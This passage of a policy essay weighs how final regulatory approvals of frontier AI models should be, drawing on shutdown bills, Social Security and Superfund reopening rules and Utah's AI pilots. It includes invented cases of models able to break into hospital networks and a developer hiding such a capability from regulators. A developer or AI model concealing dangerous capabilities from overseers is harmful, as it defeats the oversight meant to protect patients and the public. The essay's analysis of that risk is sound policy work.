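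Supporters of the Kill Switch Act make a similar commercial argument. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, head of the AI Policy Network, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let a car go fast. He expects customers to trust developers that can shut their systems down.

A developer would still have good reason to worry about either power. It would earn nothing from a suspended model, and customers who built products on the model may switch to a competitor and never return. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem for businesses that depend on a model. The Kill Switch Act would at least require the company to warn its users as far as practicable, and require the government to consider whether its shutdown rules could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Trump administration has also argued that heavy restrictions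 could make American AI companies less competitive.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have left committee by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to vote on it in September and to add rules on containing models during tests, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But on September 16, Brett Guthrie, chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI proposal, apparently this one. He said the vote might not come until 2027, according to Mark (2026) in *No AI regulation until next year*. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists that bill, H.R. 9917, as in committee too.

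The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Even if the FRONTIER Act became law early in 2027, there might be no safety finding to reopen for another year or more. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable one was licensed. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power has no such delay, so the government could suspend a model long before any assessor had examined its developer.

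## How final an AI approval should be

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary acted again. A law that created formal AI approvals would need time limits for those too. If a regulator could reopen an approval forever, the developer and the businesses that build on its model could never rely on it. If the regulator lost that power after a year, it could not reopen the approval over a dangerous capability discovered in the fourteenth month. A late withdrawal may also achieve less, because thousands of people may already have downloaded the model.

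Bankruptcy law sets no deadline for collecting an unlisted asset but allows only a year to revoke a discharge for fraud. Other areas of American law set different time limits.

### Deadlines that depend on the reason

The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, needs a better reason to reopen one of its decisions the longer it waits. Under its *Conditions for reopening*, it can reopen a decision for any reason within 12 months and for good cause within four years. It can reopen one at any time if somebody obtained the decision by fraud or "similar fault".

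Suppose the agency notifies a man on March 1, 2026 that he will receive disability benefits. For the first year, an official can reopen the case only because she reads the same medical file differently. From then until March 2030, she needs a stronger reason, such as an X-ray that nobody had seen. After that, she generally has to show that he cheated.

According to the Social Security Administration's *Reopening Determinations/Decisions Under the Rules of Administrative Finality*, good cause for reopening a decision can be new and material evidence, a clerical error, or a mistake that is obvious from the original evidence. A new interpretation of the law is not enough by itself. An AI regulator could adopt the same distinction. After the first year, it could reopen the March model's approval because researchers had new results, but not because new officials took a stricter view of the old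 ones.

A few of the grounds for reopening a case with no deadline don't depend on fault. The Social Security Administration can reopen a survivor's benefit if the worker presumed dead turns out to be alive, and it can correct a clerical error that hurt the claimant. The rules allow but don't require the agency to reopen a case, though it usually does when the conditions are met, according to its *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions*.

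This schedule handles dishonest developers better than the bankruptcy one does, because a company that hid a capability could not escape punishment by keeping the secret for a year. But it also makes most honest mistakes permanent after four years. That is tolerable when the mistake costs the government a monthly payment, but much less so when it leaves a hospital open to attack. The schedule is therefore better suited to deciding when a developer is safe from penalties than to deciding when its permission to release the model becomes final.

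### Promises that leave out the unknown

The 1980 law usually called Superfund makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. A company that agrees to clean up a site can receive a "covenant not to sue", the government's promise not to make further demands. Since 1986, the U.S. Code's *Settlements* has normally required this promise to exclude future liability for conditions that were unknown when the government certified the clean-up as complete. Congress allowed exceptions for companies that contributed very little of the waste, for some especially permanent clean-ups and for "extraordinary circumstances".

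The EPA calls this kind of exception a reopener. Its *Superfund Program; Covenants Not To Sue* (1987) added another reopener, for new information showing that a clean-up no longer protects public health or the environment. This replaced the earlier policy's stricter threshold of an "imminent and substantial endangerment".

Companies complained that the EPA might revise a clean-up plan and charge them more even though nothing had changed. The agency promised to reopen a settled clean-up only if it had received at least some of the information after the settlement. As with Social Security, reinterpreting old evidence would not be enough.

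A reopener can be expensive. AVX, an electronics company, paid $66 million plus interest in 1992 to settle claims over pollution in New Bedford Harbor, Massachusetts. The settlement let the governments reopen the case if they discovered unknown conditions, if new information showed that the remedy was not protective, or if certain costs passed $130.5 million, according to a court filing published by EPA (2013). The governments reopened negotiations in 2008 and issued a clean-up order in 2012. AVX then agreed to pay another $366.25 million plus interest, more than five times the original amount, according to EPA's *Community Update* (2013).

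The cost reopener depended only on the size of the bill, not on whether AVX had hidden anything. The new settlement has no such clause, as a law firm's comment in Mondaq's *Settling Water Based Superfund Liabilities* points out, even though the EPA expected the dredging to take 40 years and cost $1.2 billion. AVX in effect bought the finality it had not received in 1992. According to the EPA's summary of public comments, some people objected that the governments had no authority to sell it.

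New science can also reopen a finished clean-up. Feltman-Frank (2022) warned that if the EPA classed two widely used industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances, companies might have to do more work at sites they thought were finished. The EPA later did so, and in 2025 it decided to keep the designation. The chemicals had been in the ground all along. Similarly, a regulator might start to worry about an ability that every developer had openly reported but nobody had considered dangerous.

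An approval that excluded unknown capabilities would protect the public well, but it might give the developer almost no security. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, so nearly any serious discovery would fall within the exclusion. A waste site is easier to survey, because it has boundaries and engineers can drill more test holes. The exclusion makes more sense if it applies only to the permission, so that the regulator could restrict a model over a previously unknown capability but could not fine the developer for it.

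The Superfund statute also directs the government to give companies a more complete promise not to sue when their clean-up is more permanent. An AI regulator could likewise grant a longer approval to a developer that tested its model with large computing budgets and let outsiders repeat the tests.

### Approvals that expire or loosen in stages

Utah avoids much of the argument about reopening approvals by granting them for a short time. A 2024 law lets the state's AI office temporarily waive particular state rules so a company can test a product. Nolla Health is using such a waiver to let its AI prescribe acne creams and gels to adults.

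In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample once a week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

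Under this arrangement, the company has to show that its product is safe enough for the next stage, whereas a regulator that wants to reopen a full approval usually has to show that something is wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, also asks companies how they would return to an earlier stage if patients were harmed. Going back a stage is a mild form of reopening that doesn't require anyone to accuse the company of wrongdoing.

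An earlier Utah pilot showed how approving a system in stages can calm a dispute. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's system for renewing existing prescriptions. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That review limited the harm the system could do when the board raised its concerns. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials added that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

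But Utah offers companies hardly any finality. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows either side to end the agreement at any time and for any reason. FindLaw's *Utah Code § 13-72-302* gives participants no expectation of a property right or licence. A company running a small trial may accept those terms, but one that has spent billions of dollars on a model probably would not.

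Stages are also less informative for a general-purpose model. Nolla's AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and a doctor can judge each choice. A general-purpose model's hacking capability might appear only when a skilled user looks for it. If one user in 10,000 would bring it out, the chance that any of the first 500 users would is only about 5 percent. Early stages would catch common failures, but a regulator would still need specialist testing to find rare ones.

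An expiry date, like those on EU certificates for high-risk AI systems, helps more with rare capabilities, because the regulator can demand new tests with current tools at each renewal. A renewal based only on paperwork would lose this benefit.

### Who relies on an approval, and who never agreed to it

Developers want finality because they spend money on a model before they earn it back. If an official could withdraw permission at any time based on old evidence, investors would charge more for the risk or put their money elsewhere. Companies that settle Superfund cases have a similar complaint. Goldberg Segalla's *Reopener Alert*, a law firm's blog post, describes them as living with the risk of new claims over conditions nobody knew about. They still sign settlements, which suggests that they value even partial finality. However, companies that don't settle often face a government lawsuit,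 while an AI developer might be able to launch its model in another country.

Customers deserve more sympathy. A hospital might have spent six months building a system to draft discharge letters with the March model, checked the wording, trained its doctors and thrown out the old templates. A sudden withdrawal would leave it with no working system for drafting the letters.

Claude Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June 2026. It returned on July 1, first for customers who used it through Anthropic's own services. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services "as quickly as possible". Customers who got the model back had to adjust to its stricter filter.

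Still, the hospital could lose its model even if the regulator could not revoke the approval, because developers retire old models for commercial reasons. A customer that depends on a model needs a replacement plan anyway. The hospital mostly needs notice and time to switch, which a regulator can often provide without giving up its power to act.

Finality might also encourage honesty, because a developer that could lose its approval over anything it reported would have a reason to keep quiet about awkward results. This argument supports protecting developers that report promptly, but it does not require protecting a model that turns out to be dangerous.

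The first argument against making AI approvals final is that they affect people who had no say in them. Creditors in a bankruptcy normally receive notice and can question the debtor. But if criminals use an approved AI model to attack a hospital, its patients will have had no chance to object to the approval and may never have heard of it. An agreement between the developer and the regulator should not settle those patients' rights.

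The public can comment on a Superfund clean-up settlement before a court approves it, and the government can withdraw its consent if the comments reveal a serious problem. Utah's draft agreement with Doctronic leaves anyone harmed by the AI free to seek compensation from the company. An AI law could protect outsiders in both ways, by letting them comment before an approval and seek compensation afterwards if they are harmed.

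### What a withdrawal can still reach

How people get the model largely determines what a regulator can take back.

| How people use the model | What a withdrawal can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own computers | Further use, often within hours | Answers and programs that users have saved |
| Through cloud companies | Further use, once every company has acted | Saved answers and programs, and possibly some access during the delay |
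| As open weights | Downloads from official sources | Every copy people already have, including altered ones |

A model is easiest to control when it runs on the developer's own computers. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within about five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. But even a complete shutdown cannot take back what users have already obtained. If a criminal used a model in April to write a program that breaks into hospital networks, the program will still work after the model goes offline in June.

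If cloud companies resell the model, the developer also has to make sure that each of them stops offering it, and some customers may deal only with the cloud company. A withdrawal order should therefore name these companies and give them the same deadline. Otherwise the model might be withdrawn from one service but still be available to the same customer on another.

If a model's weights are open, a regulator could order the developer to take down the official download page, and law-abiding companies might stop using the model if the law required it. Criminals would keep their copies, and a better filter from the developer would not affect those copies.

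Permission to release open weights is therefore almost final from the first day, whatever the law provides, and the only effective time to refuse it is before publication. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, partly reflects this. It cites the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a model is deployed that requires a new risk assessment. A developer that had offered a model only through its own service would have to assess it again before publishing the weights.

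A regulator could go further and require a period of closed service before open release. Researchers would have, say, six months to look for hidden capabilities while the developer could still switch the model off. This would delay the benefits of open models, including outside researchers' freedom to test them without asking permission. It would also not help with anything discovered after that period.

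With open weights, the hospital that drafts discharge letters can run a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers and keep using it if the developer's service is shut down. For the same reason, the regulator cannot stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

Correcting the safety finding is still worthwhile even when a model can't be recalled. If a regulator announces that a downloaded model can break into a certain kind of hospital system, hospitals know what to repair. They may need more detail than the public should get, since a precise description could also help attackers.

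### Three discoveries under one set of rules

The rules and cases that follow are invented, and they show only how a future law might combine parts of all these systems.

The regulator could correct a safety finding at any time if new evidence contradicted it. Permission to release a model would last two years, and the developer would have to retest the model with current tools to renew that permission. During the first 12 months, the regulator could restrict the model for any safety reason it explained in writing. After that, it would need new evidence of a serious danger. In an emergency, it could suspend a model at once, with a hearing before an independent judge within 14 days.

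Penalties would follow a separate schedule. A developer would pay no penalty for a capability it could not reasonably have found, provided it reported the capability within a week of discovering it. The regulator could impose a fine for careless testing or late reporting for up to four years after the approval, and for concealment at any time. People harmed by a model could sue regardless.

The regulator approves three models on March 1, 2027, and each later turns out to be able to break into hospital networks.

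| Discovery | Safety finding | Permission to release | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2: the developer hid the capability | Set aside | Suspended until outsiders have tested the model | Fine for concealment |
| Month 14: nobody knew about it | Corrected | Narrowed to exclude the dangerous use | None if the developer reports it promptly |
| Month 40: the developer disclosed it, but the regulator underrated it | Corrected | Official downloads end, but copies remain | None |

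In May 2027 a former employee gives the regulator a test log from the developer that hid its model's capability. According to the log, engineers watched the model break into a simulated hospital in February, before they reported that it could not. The model runs only on the developer's computers, so a suspension takes effect the same day. Outsiders have to repeat the main tests because the regulator has no reason to trust the rest of the file. The model can return if it proves safe enough with stronger safeguards, because the fine punishes the developer for lying. The developer would have faced the same fine if the log had surfaced in month 40, but under the bankruptcy deadline for fraud it would have escaped the fine after a year.

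The previously unknown capability appears in May 2028, after a company releases new software that lets models work unattended for days. The developer tries the software, sees its model break in and tells the regulator within the week. The new result is enough to reopen the finding, even though the original tests were thorough. The regulator bars customers from running the model unattended but still allows ordinary conversations. It sends the same order to the cloud companies that resell the model. A factory that used the model to monitor its machines overnight gets 60 days to find a replacement, with extra supervision in the meantime. This grace period puts hospitals at risk, and the regulator would have to cancel it if anyone started using the capability in attacks.

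In the case from July 2030, the developer said from the start that its model had broken into simulated hospital networks in three of ten attempts. The regulator thought real networks would be harder to break into and approved the model, then renewed the approval in March 2029. By then the developer had published the weights, with permission. Now a gang has used a downloaded copy to shut down two hospitals.

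The attacks are new evidence, so the regulator can correct its finding and end official downloads, but this will not stop the gang. By 2030, newer models can probably do the same, so a withdrawal would achieve even less. The regulator would do more good by warning hospitals and helping them repair the flaws. The developer pays no fine because it disclosed what it knew, much as Jeanie Adair kept the money from the lawsuit her trustee had misjudged. The developer does lose its full permission, however, because the harm in this case falls on patients and not on the official who made the mistake.

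Without an attack, officials who had merely become uneasy about the old test results would have had to wait until the next renewal, in March 2031. That delay is a drawback of giving the developer some finality.

These rules still need a definition of "serious danger", and people would often dispute whether a developer's testing was careless or reasonable. A two-year term may also be too long for a model that people can connect to new software every month.

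### Would developers stop looking?

A developer might respond to rules like these by testing less, because it may lose sales if it finds and reports a dangerous capability. If it never looks, the capability may never be discovered, or only after the developer has replaced the model.

Invented figures show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a capability that would lead to a full suspension, which would cost the developer $500 million. If the developer runs the test and reports honestly, its expected cost is $102 million. If it skips the test, and outsiders have an even chance of finding the capability when it exists, its expected cost is $50 million, so skipping the test saves it $52 million on average.

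In this example, a fine for careless testing could change the result only if it exceeded $520 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would make almost no difference.

Treating early reports more gently works better. Suppose a developer that reports its own discovery usually faces a narrower restriction, which costs it $100 million. Testing then has an expected cost of $22 million, against $50 million for not testing. The regulator can offer this without accepting more danger, because a developer that finds a problem first can often prepare a fix before anyone exploits it, while an outsider's discovery may force an emergency shutdown.

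Anthropic remained willing to hear bad news after the June shutdown. As the model returned, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and invited researchers to submit new ways around the model's hacking safeguards. Anthropic is only one company, it was under heavy political pressure, and the programme is designed to find weak safeguards more than unknown capabilities. But the shutdown had given it a good reason to want to hear about the next bypass before the White House did.

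But gentler treatment fails if outsiders have little chance of finding anything. If their chance falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, the expected cost of not testing drops to $10 million, and the developer is again better off not looking. Outsiders may well have a chance that low if they can test a closed model only with its safeguards on. The regulator would then have to require tests at approval and at every renewal, or give independent testers access to the model without safeguards.
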